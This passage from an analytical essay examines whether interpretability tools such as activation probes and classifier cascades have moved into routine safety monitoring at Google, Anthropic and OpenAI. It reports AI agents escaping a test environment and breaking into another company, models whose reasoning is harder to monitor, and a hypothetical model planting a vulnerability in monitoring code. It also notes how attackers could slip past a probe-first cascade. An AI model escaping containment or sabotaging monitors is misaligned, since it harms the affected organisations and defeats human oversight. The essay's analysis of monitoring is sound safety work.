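Circuit tracing takes even more compute. It typically needs one backward pass through the model for each node in the graph, so explaining a single output token with a 1,000-node graph takes about 1,000 backward passes. Natural language autoencoders produce long descriptions, so running them on every token would multiply the compute needed for a conversation by hundreds. Developers can afford to use these tools on a few hundred audit transcripts or one serious incident, which is roughly how they use them. No company seems to run them on all of its traffic.

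### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed published account of building probes for a production model. The team set out to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because they closely resemble requests from people defending their own systems and, to some extent, ordinary programming requests. A language model can judge each prompt, but a judge about as capable as the model it guards can double the cost of the service. The team wanted probes that came close to the accuracy of such a judge at a much lower cost.

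The probes' training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the test data also differed in kind from the training data. For example, the harmless traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for testing. The harmless test prompts were all about coding, unlike the harmless validation prompts, which were all unrelated to it.

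The hardest change was in prompt length. The team left long prompts out of the training data but tested on prompts they had padded with whole code repositories. Those in the harmless set averaged over 900,000 tokens. Other test sets contained conversations that gradually turned malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

To compare classifiers on a single number, the team used a weighted average of the error rates on the different datasets,

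error = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where e is the error rate on one dataset and w is its weight. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a small rate of false alarms on ordinary requests would affect a great many users. The team also chose each probe's alarm threshold by minimising this error on the validation data.

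The simplest design, a linear probe that averages its score over all the tokens, fails on long prompts. In a hypothetical example, a 100-token attack scores +10 per token and the 900,000 harmless tokens around it score −1 each. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the attack. In the real tests, the averaging probe missed 99.13% of long-context attacks.

A probe can avoid this dilution by taking the highest score instead of the average. In the team's MultiMax design, a small neural network first transforms each activation into a vector y. Several "heads", each with its own direction v, then score every token, and the probe adds up each head's highest score:

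score = max(v₁·y) + max(v₂·y) + …

The drawback is that any one of a million tokens can get a spuriously high score. One version of MultiMax caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. For further experiments, the team selected a compromise that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest-scoring window. This usually keeps a single odd token from standing out without hiding a short attack.

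The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 designs and found one similar to MultiMax that was about as accurate as the selected probe. For each of the main designs, the team trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the best one on the validation data. Choosing a better design helped over 13 times as much as choosing a better starting point.

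| Classifier | Weighted test error | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.34% | 0.6% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 2.53% | 4.76% | 0.1% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 55.41% | 0.7% |
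| Linear probe, averaged | 6.18% | 99.13% | 1.05% |

The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.88% of long attacks when trained only on short prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory and engineers had to build a special pipeline to load them. The selected probe and AlphaEvolve's, trained only on short prompts, came close to the overall error of the attention probe trained with long prompts.

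The selected probe was therefore a little less accurate than Flash and Pro and more accurate than Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model. The paper says in one sentence that a close variant of the selected probe "outperforms all LLMs", but its table gives that variant an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's or Pro's. The ranking depends on how errors are weighted. Under an earlier scheme that gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. The team abandoned that scheme because it seemed to lead to extremely high rates of missed attacks.

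The differences near the top of the table are too small to rely on. Kramár and colleagues report wide error bars and can't separate their best probes. Some of the test sets are also small. All the error rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61. Applying the published weights to the error rates also gives higher totals than the paper reports, about 4.2% for the selected probe. The order of Flash, Pro, the selected probe, Flash Lite and the linear probe stays the same. But the selected probe's advantage over the linear one is secure, since it came out ahead every time the team resampled the results.

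These findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The probes are not a strong defence against a determined attacker. The selected probe missed 42.46% of attacks rewritten as stories, about twice the share that Flash missed. The team also says its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Cascades

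A developer can combine a probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe clears the prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and defers the uncertain ones in between to the language model. The average cost per prompt is

cost = cₚ + f · cₘ

where cₚ is the cost of the probe, cₘ the cost of the language model, and f the share of prompts deferred. If the probe costs a ten-thousandth as much as the model and defers 2% of prompts, the total is 0.0001cₘ + 0.02cₘ, or about one fiftieth of the cost of running the model on everything. Nearly all of that is the deferred share. Making the probe cheaper would save almost nothing, whereas a probe that is uncertain half as often would nearly halve the bill.

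Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The setting with the lowest error deferred 8% of prompts according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. Because the error bars overlap, the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

A cascade can outperform both of its parts when they make different mistakes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes to recognise conversations where a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%, so neither was good enough to act on alone. They sent the cases with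 probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. The combination was more accurate than either method for the same amount of compute, even with some language models that were weaker than the probe.

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes cost about a million times less than monitors, while Google estimates ten thousand times less. The ratio depends on which probe and monitor are compared, but the probe's share of the budget is negligible in either case.

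A cascade gives attackers a new target. If they can find wording that the probe confidently scores as harmless, their text never reaches the language model. A test on a fixed set of old attacks won't reveal this weakness, because nobody designed those attacks to get past the probe.

### False alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 requests in every million are attacks, an invented rate, and that a classifier has the selected Gemini probe's error rates on short prompts, with 0.7% false positives and 8.58% false negatives. Then

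attacks caught = 10 × (1 − 0.0858) ≈ 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.007 ≈ 7,000

Only about one alarm in 770 is real. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them would take over 580 hours per million requests, and a popular service handles many millions. Running the probe would cost very little by comparison. Using Flash on every request would still produce 3,000 false alarms per million, because its false positive rate is 0.3%.

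Developers therefore usually have a second model check the alarms before a person sees them. If Flash reviewed the 7,000 false alarms and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 21 would remain. That estimate is optimistic, because a harmless request that triggers the probe may well trigger Flash too. Flash flagged 14% of the harmless security questions in Google's tests, and at that rate nearly 1,000 false alarms would remain.

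Snowflake, a data company, published figures from real reviews in *Beyond the Prompt*. Its detector reads records of what AI agents did rather than activations, but its reviewers face the same problem. Of the 610 flagged sessions they examined, they confirmed 21 as dangerous and found that 561 were authorised work, much of it defensive security and troubleshooting that looked like an attack. A probe would make detection cheaper, but it wouldn't shorten these reviews.

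### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic turned to probes after its first safeguard of this kind, Constitutional Classifiers, required a lot of extra computation. These classifiers are separate language models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples that follow a written list of what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

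In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to get the same protection. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. A linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. As the first stage of a cascade, it cut the cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. They withheld the true costs for commercial reasons and hadn't tested the probes against people trying to defeat them.

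The saving from a probe looks smaller when the alternative is a small classifier. If a text classifier that costs 2% as much as the guarded model is as accurate as the probe, switching to the probe saves only 2% of the guarded model's cost. That is still a lot of money on a frontier model's traffic, but it is a weaker reason to adopt a probe than a ten-thousandfold saving.

Cunningham and colleagues compared several versions of the 2026 system on cost, resistance to attack and refusals. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

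| System | Compute (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Attackers had been getting Claude to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, which looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the output. The second system read both sides of the conversation, which made such tricks easier to spot but raised the cost by half. In the final system, a linear probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The score for those cases combines the two, with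 a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

Replacing the first stage of the text-classifier cascade with a probe made the system about eight times cheaper. The rest of the fortyfold saving that Anthropic advertises came earlier, from the cascade itself and from more efficient models. The old first stage read everything, so it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost of 27.8. The probe costs almost nothing, which leaves 23% of 27.8, or 6.4. It also escalates only 5.5% of traffic, compared with about 10% for the old first stage, which lowers the cost to 3.5, the figure in the table.

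The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% figure from the original research. In the newer measurements, the old type of system refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop is about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused fewer still. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the better score could easily be luck. The probe's clear contribution was keeping roughly the same protection at an eighth of the cost.

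The production figures come from a month of "shadow" deployment, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system scored real Sonnet 4.5 traffic alongside the safeguards in use. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0. With so little overhead, few managers would bother to argue for removing it.

### Later deployments

Anthropic later used probes with a newer model and for a different kind of misuse. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it was deploying probes to flag potential cyber misuse in real time, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*.

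OpenAI expanded its monitoring after agents running on one of its internal models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during that test. In August, it described a new system in which activation classifiers run on every token the model produces and escalate anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators.

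The whole system adds about 20% to the computation for the activity it monitors, though this varies with the workload. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* (2026) attributes this overhead to the investigators, not to the detectors that read activations. The system also takes staff time. SecurityWeek reports that staff who receive a high-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false before they must pause the activity.

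By October, OpenAI was also taking a random 5% of the traffic that its probes had cleared and sending it to the next stage, a language model that reviews the agent's reasoning and actions. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains that the company is still assessing whether probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment. If the probes flag 2% of traffic, the reviewer reads that 2% plus 5% of the remaining 98%, or 6.9% of all traffic, so the random sample costs more than twice as much to review as the flagged traffic. However, it addresses the main weakness of a cascade by letting OpenAI estimate what the probes miss.

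OpenAI skips the probe stage for its frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic, sending both straight to the language-model reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* (2026) attributes this to the probes' sensitivity but doesn't elaborate. One plausible reading is that the probes flag too much of this activity. As f in the cascade formula approaches 1, the reviewer reads nearly everything and the probes save almost nothing.

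OpenAI has left probes out of some of its most closely watched work, and the cost of running them doesn't seem to be the reason. The company considers these runs dangerous enough to pay for a full review. Probes are most useful where there is too much traffic for a full review, as in a public product. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, but this describes its monitoring in general and doesn't establish how widely it uses probes.

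### Model changes and budget cuts

Anthropic's move from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is decent evidence that probes can survive a change of model. Google's paper covers probes for only one model, so we can't tell from it whether they carried over to later versions of Gemini. Rebuilding probes for a new model should not be very hard. Google needed only a few thousand labelled prompts, and McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe improved significantly with as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used.

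The storage needed to train a probe depends on how many layers it reads. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, which lets engineers try new designs quickly. This is practical because their probes read a single layer. Anthropic's probes read every layer, and saving all those activations would take dozens of times as much space, so its engineers recompute them during training.

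No public case shows what happens to probes when a developer cuts its safety budget, and monitoring budgets have probably grown since the incidents of 2026. In a cascade, cutting the probe would make little sense, because Anthropic's second-stage classifier would then have to read all the traffic instead of 5.5%, about 18 times as much. A manager looking for savings would more likely raise the threshold for escalation or use a cheaper second stage. The probe would then stay on while the protection got worse, so anyone applying this test should also ask what share of traffic the developer escalates and who reviews the alarms.

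Cheaper text classifiers are probably a greater threat to probes than budget cuts. A developer can reuse a text classifier when it changes models, and can buy one from a company that has no access to its models' activations. If a very small classifier became as accurate as a probe, at a fraction of a percent of the guarded model's cost, the remaining saving from using a probe might not justify rebuilding it for every model release. Anthropic's results are some reason to keep probes even then, because its probe and text classifier made different mistakes and worked better together than either did alone.

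## Is it used without a dedicated interpretability team?

A white-box method passes the fourth test when people outside a dedicated interpretability team run it and act on its output. A method that only its inventors can use is still research, even when they work on a real product. Inventors change jobs or lose interest, and they can apply the method only to the problems they have time for. People other than its inventors were using RLHF by about 2023. Probes use little enough compute to run on live traffic, but that matters little if only a handful of people can build them and interpret the results.

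### Signs of handover

Handover happens when people who did not develop a method become responsible for it. Four signs would show it, though each has a look-alike.

| Sign | Good evidence | What only looks like it |
|---|---|---|
| Another team owns the method | A safeguards or platform team pays for it and decides when to change it | A product team agrees to host the researchers' pilot |
| It has documentation and an on-call engineer | Someone who has never met the inventors can repair it from written instructions | A paper with code attached |
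| People who did not develop it run it | They set it up on a new model and choose the alarm threshold | They read a dashboard that the inventors maintain |
| It would continue if the research team were dissolved | It has outlasted a reorganisation or the loss of its main developer | It has never lost anyone |

The last sign is easy to misjudge for probes because they would keep running even if a company dissolved its interpretability team. They would stop being useful at the next model unless someone retrained them, so the time to check is the first model change after the developers have left.

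Documentation matters even for a tool as simple as a linear probe. An engineer working from a textbook would probably train the probe and average its scores over the prompt, the design that failed on long prompts in Google's tests. Kramár and colleagues published better designs, so the next engineer can copy one instead of rediscovering the problem.

### Explainability tools in 2020

Explainability tools, an older family, have already been through a handover, which Umang Bhatt and colleagues described in their interview study *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They asked roughly twenty data scientists who were not using such tools what their organisations needed, and roughly thirty people how their organisations deployed them. A common kind was feature importance, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, such as how much an applicant's income counted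 towards a loan decision.

Explainability tools had spread beyond their inventors, but most of the deployments served machine learning engineers, who used the explanations to debug their own models. Few served the people affected by the models' decisions, although transparency towards those people was a large part of the case for explainability.

This counts as a handover under the fourth test because the engineers were not explainability researchers. It is an imperfect precedent for interpretability. About fifty interviews can't establish how common a practice is across an industry, and many feature-importance methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so an engineer can install one package and apply it to almost any model. Still, white-box tools could plausibly follow the same pattern, because engineers debugging a model can check an explanation against what they already know about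 the model and can use explanations too rough to help an outsider.

### Who builds and runs deployed probes

Interpretability specialists built the probes for Gemini. János Kramár and Josh Engels, who led the paper on them, also co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the statement from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Google used the paper's findings when it deployed probes against cyber misuse, but it doesn't appear to have said publicly which team now operates them or who will retrain them for later models.

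At Anthropic, the probes are part of the classifiers that guard against misuse. This is a better sign, because the classifiers existed before the probes and served a purpose without them. But the expertise still came from interpretability. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of both of Anthropic's papers on these probes, had earlier led one of the 2023 papers that introduced sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models. Techniques normally spread when researchers bring what they know to other work, but this case doesn't show whether a colleague without that background could have built the probes.

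OpenAI comes closest to having an on-call engineer, because it has staff who get half an hour to rebut a high-priority alert. They don't need to know anything about activations, since a language model examines the case first and they get an account in words. This design makes handover easier because only the lowest layer of the system requires some knowledge of internals, but somebody still has to notice when that layer stops working.

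### Two teams change direction

The two best-known interpretability teams have turned towards present-day safety problems. DeepMind's team announced its "pivot" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and would work directly on problems it thinks must be solved for advanced AI to go well, judging its progress by measurable results.

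In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda (2025) explains how he came to want this. His team spent the first half of 2024 improving SAEs' scores for reconstructing activations interpretably, and he doubts he learned much from it. He learned more once the team asked what SAEs were good for. Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 also impressed him, because it needed only the contrast between a single pair of prompts. It used almost nothing from the years of work towards near-complete understanding.

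Nanda's team now starts from a distant goal, such as keeping future models from believing they are being tested, and looks for a proxy task that can be measured on current models and should track progress towards that goal. The team still explores out of curiosity, and has been reading transcripts from Gemini 3's reinforcement learning because odd things turn up there. But after about two weeks of exploring, researchers are supposed to find an objective task they can use to test whether they have learned anything true and useful. Nanda therefore denies that the team has switched to applied interpretability.

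Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. One reason Lindsey gives is that black-box monitoring is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Incidents are another reason, and the team has worked on public accounts of recent cybersecurity incidents and of one that arose in cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The team still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training.

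These moves are doubtful evidence of absorption, even though the two teams now work on problems that their companies have. DeepMind's team looks for work where interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage, meaning they can do it better than other people in machine learning. If a method became so easy that any engineer could use it, a team following this rule would stop working on it. The team's projects, however practical, are therefore roughly the work it has not yet handed over to others.

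Nanda says that part of that advantage is being able to work with internals at all. He says the rest is skill at investigating why a model did something, which may not involve internals, and includes experience of the many confounders that mislead people who try. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, an engineer could learn to subtract one average from another in an afternoon. It takes more experience to realise that a steered model might misbehave because it has become gullible, and to design a control that would reveal this. Companies will probably manage to give other teams the tools well before they can pass on this judgement.

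He also imagined a model caught planting a serious security vulnerability in monitoring code. The model might just have been confused, and he argued that nobody would respond properly without a rigorous case for what had happened and why. Anthropic's incident investigations are this kind of work. This is some progress, because real failures now create demand for interpretability, whereas in early 2024 DeepMind's researchers were improving SAEs without knowing whether anyone needed them. But specialists still do the work themselves, more like consultants than like a team handing its methods over to others.

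A change in Anthropic's staffing could produce better evidence. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). It was then moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company also assesses whether major algorithmic advances would make models harder to monitor before it uses them in training. The reassigned engineers know how to run large systems, and most of them presumably didn't develop the interpretability tools. If some of them run white-box monitors, Anthropic will show the third sign of handover. So far, the reported moves don't show which tools they use, and they could all be using text classifiers.

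### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

A company without enough specialists can hire some from a vendor. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026 for what it calls embedded assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI promised the assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which can include snapshots of models in training, source code, data and conversations with staff.

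Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and will publish two reports. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire, by contrast, will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are to use the findings to make models safer. It will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

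Contract work may be more interesting than evaluation as a sign of absorption, because a contractor's client presumably wants the work done, whereas an evaluator can finish a report that nobody acts on. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, summarises Goodfire's announcement of an AI safety partnership with OpenAI as centred on "model forensics". Goodfire's researchers will get signals from inside models during training and look for problems that conventional monitoring could miss.

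Goodfire is supplying OpenAI with both a software platform and the researchers who use it, and the two should be scored separately. If OpenAI's engineers ran the platform themselves, people other than the method's inventors would be using it. Because Goodfire's researchers run it, OpenAI has outsourced the specialist work and still depends on specialists. Goodfire says it wants people to be able to debug and shape AI like software, but its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so its clients are getting some of the same small group of experts.

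OpenAI seems to have valued those experts very highly. IT之家 relays a report that OpenAI and Goodfire talked several times over the summer, while OpenAI was investigating incidents caused by its models, and that an OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. In February, Goodfire was worth $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

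The price is hard to interpret because buyers also pay to keep a company away from competitors, and AI valuations rose quickly in 2026. But OpenAI already had interpretability researchers, including those who found the "toxic persona" feature, and it still offered billions for more. It probably doesn't think that ordinary engineers can do the job yet.

Goodfire's managers reportedly turned the offer down because they expected to do better by selling to many AI developers. That plan depends on the platform, because a few dozen experts can't work inside every client. Goodfire's other work doesn't yet show clients using interpretability without its experts. Goodfire describes its researchers working with the medical AI team at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to find out what models trained on DNA have learned about genes and disease. (People can't read these models' outputs as they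 can read text, so looking inside is more obviously useful.) Goodfire's engineers also built the detector for personal data that Rakuten deployed. If Rakuten's staff have since retrained it on their own, it would be one of the best examples anywhere of a client taking over the work, but neither company appears to have reported this.

### Banks, governments and open tools

Banks have an unusually clear reason to use interpretability. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that companies keep AI out of high-stakes financial work partly because nobody can fully set limits on what an opaque model will do, and a few mistakes could be very costly. Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat at the British bank Barclays have developed a method of monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. They discuss it in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a podcast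 published in October by the trade publication Risk.net.

Shater and Tatsat are quants, the analysts who build a bank's mathematical models, so their work is decent evidence that interest in interpretability has spread beyond AI companies and their vendors. It is weaker evidence of handover, because they invented the method themselves, and Barclays could have a very small interpretability team without calling it one. Banks commonly have different people build and validate a model, so they already have a group that could take over such a monitor. The case would be much stronger if Barclays' validators or technology staff were confirmed to be running the monitor on a live system.

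Government evaluators, by contrast, have hired specialists. By 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had a white-box team, which worked on detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. Its access to the largest commercial models is limited, since developers rarely let outsiders see activations. After the incident in the institute's cyber testing, Anthropic's own team contributed an interpretability investigation. Amodei has since proposed a law under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models with access similar to an employee's. Such a law would increase demand for people with white-box skills, although a regulator could do the required testing with behavioural tests alone.

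Anyone can already use the tools that researchers have released for open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the training code for their natural language autoencoders, along with trained copies for popular open models, so users of those models can skip training, the most expensive step. A smaller release shows how researchers can make a tool easier to adopt. The J-lens, which Anthropic used to find the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" in Sonnet 4.5, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It relies on Jacobians, tables of how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly. The original lens averages Jacobians from many positions in many texts with equal weight, so the noisy ones distort the average.

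Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version, the J++ lens. They group similar activations into clusters, fit a separate Jacobian, Jₖ, to each, and combine them with learned weights:

J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …

The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The new lens is still one linear map per layer, so anybody who uses the J-lens can swap it in without changing the rest of their code. In the researchers' tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They released the code, the lenses and an online demonstration, and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

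That warning is sensible for researchers and for engineers deciding what to depend on. Open release removes one obstacle to handover, as it did for RLHF, but we can't tell from a release who uses the tool. Most users of interpretability libraries are probably other interpretability researchers. The released lenses also don't work on Claude or Gemini, so companies that rent those models can't use the lenses on them.

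### Agents that run the analysis

AI agents could take over the job of running interpretability tools before many engineers learn it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on a benchmark that required them to investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with access to natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines, and they could succeed without the target model's training data, which semantic search needs. Plain-English descriptions suit both agents and people because neither has to know how to interpret a graph of features.

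AuditBench's auditing agent sometimes ignored or misread accurate evidence, which is a reason for caution. Believing false evidence may be worse. The autoencoders' descriptions can include invented details. Fraser-Taliente's team checked the descriptions by other means, but an agent that doesn't could write a fluent report about a motive the target never had. An engineer who asked for the audit because no specialist was available would have trouble noticing the error.

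Agents would move the specialists' work from running analyses to checking them, which saves time only if checking is quicker. A developer could make checking quicker by planting known faults in some test models and measuring how often the agent finds them and how often it reports faults that aren't there. An engineer with no interpretability background can understand those two numbers. But they would be weak evidence of how well the agent finds other kinds of fault, and an agent built on a model similar to its target may overlook the same things the target does.

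Agent-run interpretability should count towards the fourth test if the people who request the analysis and act on it are outside the interpretability team and have a measured error rate for it. Anthropic has automated part of this work to produce the audit scores in its system cards. Anyone who reads a card can see those scores, but Anthropic hasn't identified anyone outside its research teams who runs the procedure.

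### A weaker form of the test

Some disciplines still need specialists after they have been widely adopted. Software companies have absorbed security, but they still need security teams because attackers keep inventing new methods. A probe that guards against misuse needs specialists for the same reason, and also because the model itself changes. If the fourth test required that a method need no specialists at all, security would fail it, so that reading is too strict for interpretability.

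Interpretability can usefully be compared with computer security, which counts as absorbed into practice because most routine security tasks no longer take any of the specialists' time. A web developer encrypts a site's traffic with a standard library and never speaks to a cryptographer. Another developer replaces a vulnerable component after an automatic scanner flags it. Both would still call in the specialists for a suspected break-in.

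One can express this as a simple sum. If specialists spend F hours developing and maintaining a method, and h hours on each of its n uses, then

total specialist hours = F + n·h

The strict test requires both F and h to be close to zero, while the weaker form requires this only of h. Suppose a probe takes specialists 2,000 hours to develop (F) and one hour for each new use (h), while a forensic method takes 500 hours to develop and 300 for each investigation (all invented figures). For 100 uses, the probe needs 2,100 hours and the forensic method 30,500. Other people may therefore be able to use the probe but not the forensic method, even if a larger team developed the probe.

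A method would pass the weaker form if people outside the specialist team can run its routine uses, act on the results and recognise when to refer a case. They should also have kept it working through at least one change of model with no more than occasional advice from the specialists. This last condition prevents a company from claiming a handover when the specialists still rebuild everything at each release. The weaker form also requires some routine use, so a company can't justify total dependence on its researchers by pointing out that security relies on experts too.

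Linear probes inside a cascade are the most likely to pass. Once someone has chosen the design, training a probe is ordinary machine learning, and the people who respond to its alarms read text. OpenAI's half-hour rule and Anthropic's change from one guarded model to the next are both encouraging, but we can't be confident that probes pass until one of these companies says who rebuilt them. Steering against evaluation awareness doesn't pass yet because the interpretation is hard, even though the calculation is easy. Incident investigations clearly fail for now, because specialists do nearly all the work in each one. A developer may rely heavily on these investigations and still be unable to carry one out without its interpretability team.

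## Which observations would count against the engineering-readiness view

The engineering-readiness view combines a conditional claim, that ordinary teams will adopt an interpretability tool once it is good enough, with a forecast that the tools will become good enough. If tools stay poor for another decade, the forecast will have failed, but nobody will know whether engineers would have used better ones. Only mature tools can provide evidence about the conditional claim, so anyone testing the view has to measure maturity and uptake separately.

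### Maturity and uptake

Baseline comparisons measure maturity, while routine use and use without specialists measure uptake. The cost test measures both. The amount of computation a tool needs indicates maturity, because an engineer can measure it even if no one has adopted the tool. Whether a developer keeps spending that computation indicates uptake.

A tool can reasonably be defined as mature for a given task when people who didn't invent it have shown that it beats the best sensible baseline on shifted data, and when it adds no more than about 5% to the computation of the service it protects. (An audit runs once, so its computation should be compared with that of a rival audit.) The 5% limit is a judgement, partly guided by what Anthropic did. It looked for a replacement when its first classifiers added 23.7%, and moved to a design that adds about 1%.

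Uptake means that at least two developers use the tool routinely and people other than its inventors run it. Two years is a generous allowance for the delay between maturity and uptake, since RLHF took about one, from the InstructGPT paper in 2022 to open libraries by 2023.

| | Ordinary teams use it | Ordinary teams don't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mature | The view predicts this. Linear probes in cascades come closest. | This counts most strongly against the view, once two years have passed. There is no clear case yet. |
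| Immature | Something other than quality is driving adoption. Steering tests in system cards are a partial case. | The view predicts this, but so do its rivals. Circuit tracing is an example. |

Most interpretability methods are immature and unused. Nearly every explanation predicts this, so it is weak evidence for any of them. SAE steering is an example, since it did far worse than prompting when Wu and colleagues compared the two.

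Developers might use an immature tool to improve their reputation. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Stephen Casper began to wonder how much of the Anthropic interpretability team's agenda was practical safety work and how much was "safety washing", done to score points in the media and with governments. That motive fits poorly with the unflattering white-box results in Anthropic's later system cards. Developers may instead use a crude tool because no other tool can do the job, as with suppressing evaluation awareness, which no prompt can do. One should therefore check that a better alternative existed before blaming some other motive.

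### Four rival explanations

Developers may not use interpretability because black-box methods suffice. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, argues that anything someone wants to do with interpretability could probably be done better without it. It gives the example that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a GPT-like model, its researchers would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting. Researchers also tend to use interpretability only after they have noticed a phenomenon by other means. They observed "grokking", in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, before they looked inside the network for the cause.

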